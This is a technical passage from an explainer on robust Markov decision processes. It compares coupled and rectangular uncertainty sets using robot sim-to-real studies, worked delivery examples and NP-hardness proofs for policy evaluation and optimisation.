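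Results for whole robots are less clear-cut. Sobanbabu and colleagues fitted 13 parameters for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot: ten for the mass, center of mass and inertia of the trunk, and three for the saturation levels of the hip, thigh and calf motors. They then steered the robot by hand for 60 seconds and compared its motion with simulated clips of about 1.5 seconds. The fitted model's error was lower than the uncorrected model's by 33 percent for position, 28 percent for joint angles and 9 percent for velocity. A few shared parameters therefore accounted for a substantial part of the error, but most of it remained.

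The remaining error isn't necessarily all local. A first fit of the same 13 parameters had reduced the three errors by only 13, 11 and 5 percent. Sobanbabu and colleagues then searched for commands that would make the robot's motion as sensitive as possible to the parameters, collected new data and fitted again. With the new data, the same parameters explained more of the error, so more of it was shared than the first fit had indicated. Both fits left out joint friction, delay and the masses of the legs, which might have explained more.

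In tests of jumping with a turn, Sobanbabu and colleagues found that using a single saturation level for all the motors increased task error by 17 percent compared with no correction, while using separate levels for the hip, thigh and calf motors reduced it by 24 percent. These are task results, but they suggest that a cause of error can be common to all the states of one motor without being common to all the motors.

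Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a longer list of 49 parameters: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each of a robot's 12 joints, and one command delay for the whole robot. They needed about 20 seconds of data, recorded while the robot hung in the air and moved its legs. The estimated delay was 7.5 milliseconds on both ANYmal and Tytan, another four-legged robot. Joints of the same type also had similar inertia and damping, so there are probably fewer than 49 separate causes of error.

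With these numbers, the simulator closely matched the robots in the air under controller settings outside the fitting data. Policies trained in it also walked on the real robots. On the ground, Tytan's forward and turning speeds matched the simulation. The torques measured in one leg also matched the commanded torques well, with small deviations at the knee as the foot lifted off. This is consistent with mostly shared error, perhaps with some local error around contact. But most of the evidence is in plots, so there is no percentage to compare with the 33 percent for the Go2. *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) reports a similar pattern with nine fitted parameters. Joint friction and delay accounted for much of the gap, and a learned motor model reduced it further, but noticeable discrepancies remained.

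The best evidence for shared error comes from a correction learned in one kind of motion and tested in another. *Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a residual model on six and a half minutes of walking by a Unitree G1 humanoid. The model adjusts each joint's command using the last 60 milliseconds of the joint's speed and of the difference between its commanded and actual angles. Joints with the same motor type share a network. The model has no information about the robot's posture or contacts, so it can't store a separate correction for each situation.

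Fey and colleagues then replayed commands from running, which was absent from the training data. The correction reduced the mismatch in total torque between simulator and robot by 69.2 percent. If the errors had been specific to the states visited while walking, a correction learned from walking should have helped little with running. But this measure adds up the size of the torque over all joints and times before comparing the totals, so too much torque at one moment can cancel too little at another. The result therefore doesn't mean that 69 percent of the error disappeared in each state. The model also ignores motor temperature and interactions between motors.

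### The right number under the wrong name

A successful fit shows that one number can correct many states, but not that the number is the physical quantity it is named after. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing values that reproduce real behavior even if they differ from measured ones, because they can compensate for details that the simulator omits. In one of its examples, the simulator's time step makes a controller react only at fixed intervals. The controller then behaves like a continuous one with somewhat different damping and inertia, so adjusting those two values can compensate for the interval.

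Bjelonic and colleagues fitted the inertia of a single motor bolted to a frame and got within 2 to 15 percent of the calculated value, depending on the load. When they switched on the motor's built-in friction compensation software, the fitted inertia rose by a constant amount. On the complete Tytan robot, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times what they expected from the motor and its software. They attribute the difference partly to a design file that underestimated the leg's inertia.

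A parameter shared across states links their errors and so breaks rectangularity, whatever the parameter physically represents. Its physical meaning does matter to an engineer who builds a coupled set from physical measurements, because an interval around the measured inertia may exclude the value at which the simulator best matches the robot. The certificate's condition would then fail even though the engineer had identified the right parameter and measured it correctly.

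### Are contact errors independent?

Parameters shared across states can capture some of a simulator's behavior even for impacts. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimeter acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They fitted one friction, one stiffness and one damping value in each of three simulators. The simulated cube's position was off by an average of 13.5 percent of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9 percent in Bullet and 25.1 percent in MuJoCo. Acosta and colleagues considered this surprisingly accurate for impacts without much bounce, but the simulators generally failed to reproduce elasticity.

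The average orientation error in Drake was 16.5 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. One set of contact parameters therefore suited some tosses much better than others. Local error would produce this variation, but so would a shared error if a tiny difference at the first impact decided which way the cube tumbled. The fitted friction coefficients were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, while a tilt test of the real cube gave 0.18. The fitted values are again numbers that make a particular simulator work, and no modest interval around 0.18 contains all three.

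Contact also makes predictions sensitive to the exact state. In the simulator that Fey and colleagues used, raising the robot by 2 millimeters roughly halves the normal force, and tilting it by two degrees changes the supporting moment by about 45 percent. A simulator can therefore be accurate in one state and badly wrong in another that looks almost the same. This favors a model that lets errors vary considerably from one contact state to another, though they need not be fully independent.

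However, an error that appears only in particular places can still have a single cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines failures in simulated benchmarks for robot policies. Five of the tasks in one benchmark involve placing objects in thin-walled containers. In those tasks, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included a sudden motion that neither the robot nor gravity could explain, compared with only 12 of 146 failures in the benchmark's other 45 tasks. In a typical case, the policy put a can into a basket and the simulator ejected it at several meters per second.

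Zhou and colleagues traced these failures to one fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, the physics engine behind the benchmark, though the failures alone would suggest a local error. Because of the threshold, the engine mishandled small pieces of thin walls and reported overlaps of about two centimeters between objects that weren't touching, then pushed them apart within a single time step. With the smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, the number of scripted demonstrations in which this happened fell from 18 to 1 in one task and from 6 to 0 in another.

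Zhou and colleagues checked the simulator's contacts against the objects' geometry rather than recordings of real robots, so their counts don't measure the reality gap. They do show that errors can be local without being independent. The threshold has no effect in most states, but in the states where it matters, the errors appear and disappear together. A rectangular set would treat the errors for a basket and a stack of bowls as unrelated, which is reasonable if an engineer hasn't found the threshold and so can't see the connection.

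### Learned simulators and software agents

A *world model* is a simulator that has no equations of physics, only a neural network trained to predict what happens next, so its errors needn't correspond to any physical quantity. All its predictions use the same weights, so errors in similar states are probably related, but few measurements compare the predictions with reality. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) describes a suitable experiment, in which a network is trained on 10,000 simulated cube tosses, adjusted with 400 real ones and tested on another 85. However, its error measure averages position and orientation errors along each trajectory, and this average can't separate shared errors from local ones.

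*TourPhysics* (2026) reports a contact-timing error of 3.33 seconds for a world model that generates video, the lowest among the systems it compares. It measures this error against a physics simulator, not the real world. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) considers shared causes of error. A robot on snow and a robot on dry ground can have the same recorded state but move differently, because the state doesn't include friction. The paper's experiments run entirely in simulation, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

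Developers also train and test language-model agents in simulated environments, where an action may be a call to a software tool. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the differences between simulation and real use by the elements of an MDP. It cites a test in which GPT-5's error rate was 13.5 percent for requests in English and 28.5 percent for those in Chinese. A common failure was to copy words from the user's language into fields that required English. A single cause therefore affected many calls, but these were mistakes by the agent, not errors in simulated transition probabilities.

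Liu and colleagues list timeouts, partial failures and incomplete data as likely differences between transitions in test environments and those in real ones. They don't measure how often these problems occur together. An outage at one provider could disable many tools at once, and a test environment that draws each failure independently would rarely produce that.

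## How much is lost by ignoring the correlation?

Ignoring the correlation can lose nothing, or it can make a guarantee many times smaller than necessary and lead the engineer to choose a worse policy. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether a single kernel is the worst one in every state. In both cases, the guarantee is still valid if the true kernel lies in the coupled set.

### An error on the safe side

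Let U be a coupled set, Ũ its s-rectangular extension and Û its sa-rectangular extension. Since Ũ contains U and Û contains Ũ, every policy π satisfies

min over Û of R(π, P) ≤ min over Ũ of R(π, P) ≤ min over U of R(π, P).

As long as the true kernel is in U, ignoring the correlation between states may make the performance guarantee too conservative, but the guarantee still holds.

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that this also holds separately in every state. To see why, take any kernel P in U and start robust value iteration for π from the policy's values under P. In each state, the update takes a minimum over a set of rows that includes P's own, so it can lower the value but not raise it. Each later round starts from values no higher than before, so it can't raise them either. The iteration converges to the worst-case values over the extension, so these are no higher than the values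 under P in any state.

The engineer also uses the uncertainty set to choose a policy. Let π_rect be the policy with the highest worst-case value over the extension, z_rect that value, and z the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves over U. Then

z_rect ≤ min over U of R(π_rect, P) ≤ z.

The difference between z_rect and the middle term is how much the certificate understates what π_rect guarantees. This understatement doesn't affect how well the robot performs. The difference between the middle term and z is lost performance, because another policy would have guaranteed more. Evaluating π_rect again over U would correct the understatement but wouldn't recover the lost performance.

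### Two legs and one parameter

Suppose the robot must complete both legs of a delivery. The difficulty of both legs depends on a shared parameter p, which the engineers know only to be between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is the probability of completing the delivery, without discounting.

If leg 1 succeeds with probability p and leg 2 with probability 1 − p, the delivery succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is lowest at the ends of the range, p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, where it equals 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Over the rectangular extension, the adversary can choose p = 0.3 for leg 1 and p = 0.7 for leg 2. Each leg then succeeds with probability 0.3, which no single value of p allows, and the delivery succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

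If both legs instead succeed with the same probability p, the worst case is p = 0.3 for each, and both sets give 0.09. The extension still contains many impossible kernels, but none is worse than the worst of the possible ones, so the engineer loses nothing by ignoring the correlation.

The gap between the coupled and rectangular worst cases compounds as opposed legs are added. With ten legs that alternate between p and 1 − p, the coupled worst case is 0.21⁵, or about 0.0004, and the rectangular one is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, which is smaller by a factor of about 69. Few engineers would care about the difference between two such small numbers, but the gap also compounds in tasks whose steps rarely fail. Suppose the shared parameter moves each leg's success probability between 0.91 and 0.99, in opposite directions for alternate legs, so that each pair adds up to 1.9. Ten legs then have a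 coupled worst case of 0.59 and a rectangular one of 0.39. If every leg succeeded with probability 0.95, the result would be 0.60, so the shared error does almost no harm, but the rectangular bound is still about 0.2 below the coupled worst case.

Suppose the robot can avoid the two opposed legs by taking a safe route that succeeds with probability 0.15 whatever p is. An engineer who uses the extension compares 0.15 with the 0.09 certified for the two legs and chooses the safe route, even though the two legs have a guaranteed success probability of 0.21. This choice lowers the robot's chance of success at every possible value of p, by 0.06 at the ends of the range and by 0.10 in the middle. The certificate of 0.15 is exact for the safe route, so the entire loss is in performance. Without the safe route, there would be only one policy, so performance would be unaffected and the only loss would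 be a certificate that is too low. If the safe route's success probability were below 0.09 or above 0.21, both methods would lead to the same choice.

The link doesn't have to be exact to identify the better route. Suppose leg 2 succeeds with probability 1 − p + e, where e is a separate error of at most ε in either direction, and that probability still lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The coupled worst case is then 0.3 × (0.7 − ε). It falls steadily from 0.21 for a perfect link to 0.09 at ε = 0.4, where every combination of the two legs' probabilities is possible. It stays above the safe route's 0.15 as long as ε is below 0.2.

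Using the extension can also cause an engineer to miss a chance to hedge. Suppose leg 1 succeeds with probability p, and the robot can complete leg 2 by method A, with success probability p + 0.05, or method B, with success probability 1 − p. Over the sa-rectangular extension, the worst-case probabilities are 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B, so the engineer picks A and gets a guarantee of 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.11, for both legs. But A is least reliable when leg 1 is, and B is most reliable then, so choosing B would guarantee 0.21 over the coupled set, twice as much as A.

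The s-rectangular extension falls in between, because it keeps the link between A and B, which belong to the same state. Its best policy chooses between them with a fair coin and completes leg 2 with probability 0.525 whatever p is, which gives a guarantee of about 0.16. This hedges A against B but can't account for how either method hedges leg 1.

### When is the extension exact?

For a fixed policy, the extension gives the exact worst case if a single kernel in U is the worst in every state. If the starting state is known, states that the policy can't reach under that kernel don't matter. With opposed legs, no such kernel exists. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the adversary's worst-case kernels in this situation as "conflicting". Simultaneous solvability requires such a kernel to exist for each possible payoff, but an engineer with one task needs it only for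 that task.

After running robust value iteration over the extension, the engineer can check which value of the shared parameter is worst in each state. If the same value is worst everywhere, the policy's bound is exact. If the worst value differs between states that the policy reaches, and none of the minima are tied, the bound is too low.

To rule out lost performance as well, the check must include the actions the policy rejects. In the safe-route example, the chosen policy's bound is exact, and the conflict appears only along the rejected route. If one kernel in U is the worst for every state and action, no policy can earn more than z_rect under it. No policy's worst-case value over U can then exceed z_rect, so z equals z_rect.

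The extension is therefore exact when the uncertainty comes from a single parameter and moving it in one direction never helps in any state. With several independent parameters, the same must hold for each, though the direction can differ. A longer motor delay probably makes control harder in most states, so ignoring the correlation should often make little difference. Friction is more likely to have conflicting effects, since more of it can make a crate harder to push but easier to stop.

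An extension can be much larger than the original set without giving a worse bound. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets of kernels that are mixtures of known models with uncertain weights. It compares them with *d-rectangular* sets, in which a kernel mixes several distributions with known weights and each distribution varies independently. In a three-state example, the smallest d-rectangular set that covers the mixture set is strictly larger. The paper notes that this one example doesn't show that mixture sets are less conservative in general. Even in this example, the larger set lowers a policy's bound only if one of the added kernels is worse for that policy than all the original ones.

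### One joint region or many separate balls

Joint confidence regions link the rows differently, through a budget for the total error. They suit independent sampling errors, which partly cancel because some estimates are too high and others too low. Using a separate ball around each row does not account for this cancellation, since the adversary can choose the worst point in every ball at once.

Suppose a task has 100 states, each with one unknown success probability, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. The estimated return is 0.8, and the real return is 0.001 lower than that for each estimate that is too high by 0.01. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the error in the return has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.001 = 0.01. For a policy chosen before anyone saw the data, a 95 percent lower bound is 0.8 − 0.016, or about 0.78.

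An engineer can cover all 100 probabilities simultaneously with 95 percent confidence by dividing the allowed 5 percent chance of error equally among them. Each interval then extends 3.48 standard errors to either side of its estimate. The adversary moves every probability to the bottom of its interval, which lowers the return from 0.80 to 0.45.

The joint region instead limits the sum of the squared errors, with each error measured in standard errors. For 100 probabilities and 95 percent confidence, the chi-squared distribution gives a limit of about 124. The adversary does the most damage by making the error in each state equal, at about 1.1 standard errors, which lowers the return by 0.11, to 0.69.

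Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, argue that joint regions make the best use of limited data. They start from the maximum likelihood estimate, the kernel that makes the observed transitions most probable, which here is given by the observed frequencies. They surround it with the same kind of log-likelihood region that Nilim and El Ghaoui considered. With enough data, the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic around its peak, so the region is approximately an ellipsoid. The Cramér–Rao inequality, a limit on the precision of estimates, implies that for large samples no unbiased estimator has a smaller covariance than the maximum likelihood estimate. Li and colleagues conclude from this that the ellipsoid is asymptotically the smallest region at its confidence level.

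They also cite results from large deviations theory, which studies the probabilities of rare events. According to these results, another coupled set, based on conditional relative entropy, gives the best trade-off between the performance estimated from the data and the risk that the real performance is worse.

But the smallest region doesn't give the best bound for every policy. Suppose the return in the example depended on only one of the 100 probabilities. The adversary could then use the whole joint budget to move that probability by √124, or about 11, standard errors, while the separate interval allows only 3.48. If the return depends equally on k of the probabilities and not on the others, the joint region gives the better bound only when k is more than about ten.

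Both bounds are also far below the 0.78 that was possible for a single policy, and better coupling wouldn't fix this. Petrik and Russel explain that a confidence region has to contain the true row, so its bound holds for every value function that might multiply that row. Robust value iteration needs a bound only for the value function it computes. Petrik and Russel use this weaker requirement to build smaller sets, which are still rectangular.

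Joint regions also depend on the errors being independent. If a common cause made all 100 estimates too high by 1.2 standard errors, the sum of squares would be 144, and the true kernel would be outside the joint region but still well inside every separate interval.

### Comparisons on test problems

The clearest measurement of lost performance comes from a machine-replacement problem in Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The machine has eight working states and two repair states. In each period the operator either repairs it or does nothing, aiming to minimize the discounted cost. Wiesemann and his co-authors built an ellipsoidal joint region from a record of past transitions and compared the policy for this region with the policies for its rectangular extensions.

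Li and colleagues report that, under the true kernel, the policy for the s-rectangular extension had a cost up to 30 percent higher than the coupled policy, and the policy for the sa-rectangular extension had a cost up to 60 percent higher. With five unknown parameters and records of 500 to 5,000 steps, the coupled policies had costs between 5.99 and 6.06, while the best possible cost was 5.98. Because these are costs under the true kernel rather than worst-case bounds, they show that ignoring the correlation led to worse decisions, not only to more pessimistic bounds.

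However, an engineer who wanted a rectangular set could build separate intervals directly from the data instead of extending a joint region. The extension lets every row use the entire error budget, which makes the intervals wider. In the example with 100 states, each interval would extend 11 standard errors instead of 3.48, and the adversary could lower the return by 1.1 instead of 0.45, which makes the bound useless. The effect should be smaller in the machine problem, which has only five parameters, because a similar calculation makes the extension's intervals about 30 percent wider than separate ones. Still, the penalties of 30 and 60 percent probably overstate what a well-designed rectangular set would lose.

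*Robust Markov Decision Process* also reports higher worst-case values for a set based on shared factors than for an s-rectangular one.

The largest published differences are in Schnitzer and colleagues' experiments, but they mostly measure a different benefit of shared parameters. For example, suppose the data in the two-leg task place leg 1's success probability between 0.4 and 0.7 and leg 2's between 0.2 and 0.5. With unrelated intervals, the worst case is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the engineers know that the probabilities are p and 1 − p, the data on leg 2 also imply that p is between 0.5 and 0.8. Combining this with the data on leg 1 leaves p between 0.5 and 0.7. The lowest probabilities for the legs are now 0.5 and 0.3, so the worst case is 0.15 even if the adversary can use a different p in each leg. If the adversary must use the same p in both, the worst case rises to 0.21.

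Schnitzer and colleagues measured the improvement that corresponds to the step from 0.08 to 0.15. They combined the data from all transitions into one region of possible parameters, then relaxed this region to a rectangular set so they could use robust value iteration. Their baseline pooled data only from transitions whose probabilities had identical formulas. For six kinds of problem, they sampled 100,000 trajectories and computed bounds, at 99.9 percent confidence, on the performance of the true model's optimal policy.

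For the Mars rover on a 50-by-50 grid, the baseline bounded the policy's success probability only between 0 and 0.797. Combining the data narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515. In a betting game of 50 rounds, the guaranteed expected winnings rose from 14.4 to 25.8 coins. The gain was smaller in an aircraft problem, where the guaranteed probability of avoiding a collision and reaching the goal rose from 0.67 to 0.719.

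Schnitzer and colleagues didn't compute the coupled worst case, but their results limit how much it could improve the guarantee. The rover policy's true success probability was about 0.50. If the true parameters are in the region, the coupled worst case can't exceed this, so it could improve on 0.488 by at most about 0.01. In the betting game, the same reasoning allows a gain of at most a little over one coin. After 100,000 trajectories, the region is so small that it hardly matters whether the adversary uses the same point in every state or a different point in each.

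Combining the data also tests the assumed link. If the data placed both legs' success probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, no value of p would fit, since the two probabilities must add up to 1, and the region would be empty. Schnitzer and colleagues show that when the assumed formulas are correct, the region is empty with probability at most 0.001 at their confidence level. An empty region is therefore strong evidence that the formulas are wrong. Unrelated intervals can't provide this test, because some kernel always fits them.

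Small regions like these require data from the real system. An engineer who is only judging the plausible range of friction can't narrow it by running more simulations. The range may stay as wide as the 0.3 to 0.7 range for p, and then forcing the adversary to use a single value can still raise the worst case from 0.09 to 0.21.

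## Why are coupled uncertainty sets hard to solve?

With a rectangular set, finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP in which the adversary makes the decisions. A coupled set rules out many combinations of rows, so the adversary has to compare whole kernels, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of states.

The formal term for this difficulty is NP-hardness. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this.

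### Three problems

An engineer with a coupled set may want to evaluate a fixed policy or find the best one, either exactly or within some tolerance ε. These problems can differ greatly in difficulty. If the robot has only one action in each state, there is only one policy, so finding the best one is trivial, but computing its worst-case value can still be NP-hard. If the set is a finite list of kernels, finding the best policy can be NP-hard, but evaluating a stationary policy is easy, because the computer can solve one linear system for each kernel and take the lowest return.

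Approximation matters because engineers rarely need an exact answer, and sometimes a computer can't write one down. In an example from Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* with two states, whole-number rewards and a discount factor of ½, the best stationary policy chooses one action with probability √3 − 1, an irrational number whose decimal digits never end or repeat.

### A tour of the graph

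One proof that policy evaluation is hard starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The problem is to decide whether a directed graph, a set of vertices joined by one-way edges, has a route along its edges that visits every vertex exactly once and then returns to its starting point. This problem is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that turns any instance of it into a policy evaluation problem.

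Each vertex becomes a state with a single action. The robot starts at a vertex called home and earns 1 whenever it is there, including at the start, and nothing elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every kernel in which the robot moves only along edges and the probabilities entering each vertex add up to 1. The probabilities leaving each vertex also add up to 1, as in any kernel, so each kernel in the set is a doubly stochastic matrix. The condition on incoming probabilities couples the states. For example, if one vertex sends the robot to B with certainty, no other vertex can send it to B.

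The adversary wants to keep the robot away from home for as long as possible. Let τ be the number of steps between one visit home and the next. Every visit starts the process afresh, so the expected return is

1 / (1 − E[γ^τ]).

Under a doubly stochastic kernel, the robot in the long run spends equal time at all the vertices it keeps visiting. If the graph has |V| vertices, the average of τ is therefore at most |V|. Since γ^τ is convex in τ, its average is at least γ raised to the average of τ, which is at least γ^|V|. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γ^|V|).

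The worst-case value equals this bound exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. If there is a cycle, the adversary can choose the kernel that follows it, and τ is always |V|. Conversely, if some kernel attains the bound, τ must always be |V|. By a theorem of Birkhoff, any doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which gives every vertex a different successor. Following one of these permutations from home traces a closed loop. If the loop missed a vertex, the robot could follow it and return home in fewer than |V| steps, which is impossible. The loop therefore visits every vertex, so it is a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast algorithm for deciding whether the worst-case value is at most 1/(1 − γ^|V|) would therefore also decide whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

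For example, the graph could have four vertices: home, A, B and C. From home the robot can only go to A. From A it can go home or to B, from B it can go home or to C, and from C it can go to B or stay where it is. This graph has no Hamiltonian cycle, because the robot can enter and leave C only through B. The condition on incoming probabilities leaves one number free, the probability λ that the robot goes from A to B. The probabilities of going from B to home and of staying at C must both equal λ.

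With γ = 0.9, a Hamiltonian cycle would give a return of 1/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.91. When λ is 1, the robot circles through home, A and B, and the return is 3.69. When λ is 0, it shuttles between home and A, and the return is 5.26. The adversary does best with λ at about 0.7, which lowers the return to 3.20, still above 2.91. Ordinary robust value iteration would give a return of 1, because it would use λ = 1 at A, λ = 0 at B and λ = 1 at C, so the robot would go straight to C and never come home.

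### From exact values to approximate ones

The Hamiltonian cycle proof is about exact values, and it can depend on differences too small to matter to an engineer. With 100 vertices and γ = 0.9, a tour of the whole graph gives a return only about three millionths lower than a tour that misses one vertex.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved a stronger result in the 2013 version of their paper, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Evaluating a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, and even approximating its worst-case value is NP-hard. "General" means the result covers the class of all uncertainty sets, with no rectangularity condition. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in its description are small.

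The 2013 result is about evaluating policies and doesn't settle how hard it is to find a good one. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider showed in 2001 that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, and Ou and Bi later proved that finding the best policy for a finite list of kernels is also NP-hard. Neither proof covers approximation. Mannor, Mebel and Xu stated a hardness result for approximation in 2012, but Kitamura and colleagues note that its proof isn't publicly available. It therefore seemed possible that a fast algorithm could find nearly optimal policies whenever it could evaluate them.

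### Going downhill

Several researchers believed they had such an algorithm, projected subgradient descent. The papers on it usually count costs instead of rewards, so the adversary picks the kernel with the highest expected cost. The algorithm starts with any stationary policy, which is a table of action probabilities. At each step it finds a worst kernel for the current policy and calculates how the cost under that kernel would change with each probability. It then moves the probabilities slightly in the direction that lowers the cost and replaces the result with the nearest table of valid probabilities. None of this requires rectangularity, so the algorithm can run on a list of two kernels as easily as on a rectangular set.

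Descent can get stuck at a local minimum, a policy that is better than all similar policies but not the best overall. With a single known kernel, this can't happen if the robot has some chance of starting in every state. Although the cost isn't a convex function of the policy, it has a property called *gradient dominance*, which means that a policy's excess cost is at most a constant times a measure of how steeply small changes to the policy could lower its cost. Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed in 2023 that a version of this property holds for every compact uncertainty set, and Kitamura made a similar claim in 2025 with a different group of co-authors. If they were right, descent would get within ε of the lowest worst-case cost in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. Kitamura and colleagues also attribute this belief to Li, Kuhn and Sutter, citing their 2023 paper on non-rectangular sets.

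Both proofs contain mistakes. Wang, Ho and Petrik bounded a policy's excess cost by a quantity that is never positive when costs are non-negative, so their inequality can hold only for a policy that is already optimal. The 2025 proof fails when several kernels are tied for worst. Suppose that raising some action probability would lower the cost under one kernel and raise it equally fast under another. The policy could be improved under either kernel alone, but the two slopes average to zero, which can pass the algorithm's test for a minimum. The proof relied on averaging making no difference. An erratum to the 2025 paper acknowledged the errors in both proofs but gave no counterexample, so the claim itself might still have been true.

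Kitamura and colleagues show that it is false, using an example with three states, two actions and two kernels. The states are s₁, s₂ and s₊. Each departure from s₊ costs 1, and all other transitions cost 0. The robot starts in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9. Under the first kernel, action a₁ leads to s₁ from both s₁ and s₂. Action a₂ keeps the robot in s₂ if it is already there. From s₁, a₂ takes the robot to s₊, and the robot then moves to s₂. The second kernel is the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped.

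If the robot always chooses a₁, it never enters s₊, so it incurs a cost only if it starts there. The worst-case cost is 0.1. If it always chooses a₂, it may also visit s₊ once from its starting state, which adds 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 for a total of 0.505. After that it stays in a zero-cost state.

A small change from a₂ toward a₁ makes the policy worse. Under the first kernel, the robot spends most of its time in s₂. Whenever it chooses a₁ there, it moves to s₁, and from s₁ it will probably go to s₊ and incur the cost again. Under the second kernel, the same thing happens if it chooses a₁ in s₁. If the robot chooses a₁ 10 percent of the time in both states, the worst-case cost rises from 0.505 to 1.11. At 50 percent the cost is 1.94, and it doesn't fall below 0.505 again until the robot chooses a₁ about 95 percent of the time.

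Kitamura and colleagues prove that "always a₂" is a strict local minimum, so every sufficiently small change to it raises the worst-case cost. If descent starts there with small enough steps, no action probability ever moves more than three times the step size. When a step raises the probability of a₁ in one state, the other kernel becomes the worst case. The next step then undoes the change and may make a similar one in the other state.

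The algorithm fails here even though the problem is easy. In the rectangular extension, a₁ still leads only to s₁ or s₂, so "always a₁" still costs 0.1. No policy can cost less, because the robot sometimes starts in s₊. Ordinary robust value iteration would therefore find the best policy, even though the set is coupled.

Kitamura and colleagues also identify two conditions under which descent does find nearly optimal policies, provided that the robot can start in any state. One is that every policy has a unique worst-case kernel. The other is that, among each policy's worst-case kernels, one gives the highest cost for every action in every state. All sa-rectangular sets meet the second condition. They conjecture that descent also succeeds for s-rectangular sets. Their bound on the number of steps contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9, so the proof doesn't guarantee that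 descent will be fast in practice.

A designer can make the worst kernel unique, even for a convex coupled set, by penalizing the adversary heavily enough for moving away from the nominal model. But the penalty lowers the calculated cost, so the true worst-case cost may be higher. To get a valid certificate, the designer would have to add back the largest penalty for any kernel in the set.

### A finite list of kernels

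Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is a finite list of kernels, where evaluating a policy is easy. Replacing descent with a better algorithm therefore can't make the general problem fast to solve unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. The corresponding robust problem has a state for each clause and each variable, and a kernel for each clause that sends the robot from the start to that clause's state. There the robot picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state, where it answers "true" or "false". If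 the answer satisfies the clause, the robot goes to a state where it never receives a penalty. Otherwise it goes to a state where it receives a penalty of 1 at every step forever.

A stationary policy must answer in the same way whichever clause the robot came from. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, a policy that follows it has zero cost under every kernel. If no assignment does, every policy, even a randomized one, has a worst-case cost of at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). This is because the policy's more likely answers in the variables' states form an assignment, which must fail at least one clause. In that clause, the policy gives the wrong answer for each of the three variables with probability at least 1/2.

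With γ = 0.9, the lowest worst-case cost is therefore either 0 or at least 3.645, and the highest possible cost is 7.29. Even a very rough approximation is enough to tell whether the formula has a solution. In the Hamiltonian cycle proof, by comparison, the answer could depend on a difference of a few millionths.

A rectangular calculation is fast here partly because it doesn't distinguish formulas that have a solution from those that don't. In the s-rectangular extension, the adversary can decide separately in each variable's state which answer is wrong. If every variable has to be true for some clauses and false for others, the calculated cost is at least 3.645 whether or not the formula has a solution. Ou and Bi make a related observation about their own proof, which also uses logical formulas. They note that if each clause had its own copy of every variable, the problem would split into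 separate parts and be solvable in polynomial time.

The 3-SAT construction requires a policy with no memory. A robot that remembered which clause it came from could always give an answer that satisfies that clause, so it would never incur a penalty. Coupled sets can still be hard when the policy has memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports that finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard even when the set contains only two kernels.

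### Safety constraints

Engineers often want to keep several quantities within limits, such as a robot's energy use, wear and expected number of collisions. In the robust version of this problem, a policy must stay within every limit under every kernel in the set. If the set is sa-rectangular, checking a given policy is easy, since each limit requires only an ordinary robust evaluation. But Kitamura and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stationary policy stays within all the limits is NP-hard, even for finite sa-rectangular sets.

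The costs now link the states. Keeping every cost within the same limit amounts to doing well against an adversary who picks one cost function from a list, and each function sets the costs in all the states at once. Kitamura and colleagues use this link to encode the 3-SAT problem, with one cost function for each clause. The adversary can send the robot to any clause, but under each cost function the matching clause has the highest cost. With γ = 0.9, if the formula has a solution, some policy keeps every cost at or below 8.18. If it has none, every policy has at least one cost of 8.55 or more. A designer who set the limit at 8.18 would therefore have to determine whether the formula has a solution to find out whether the specification was achievable.

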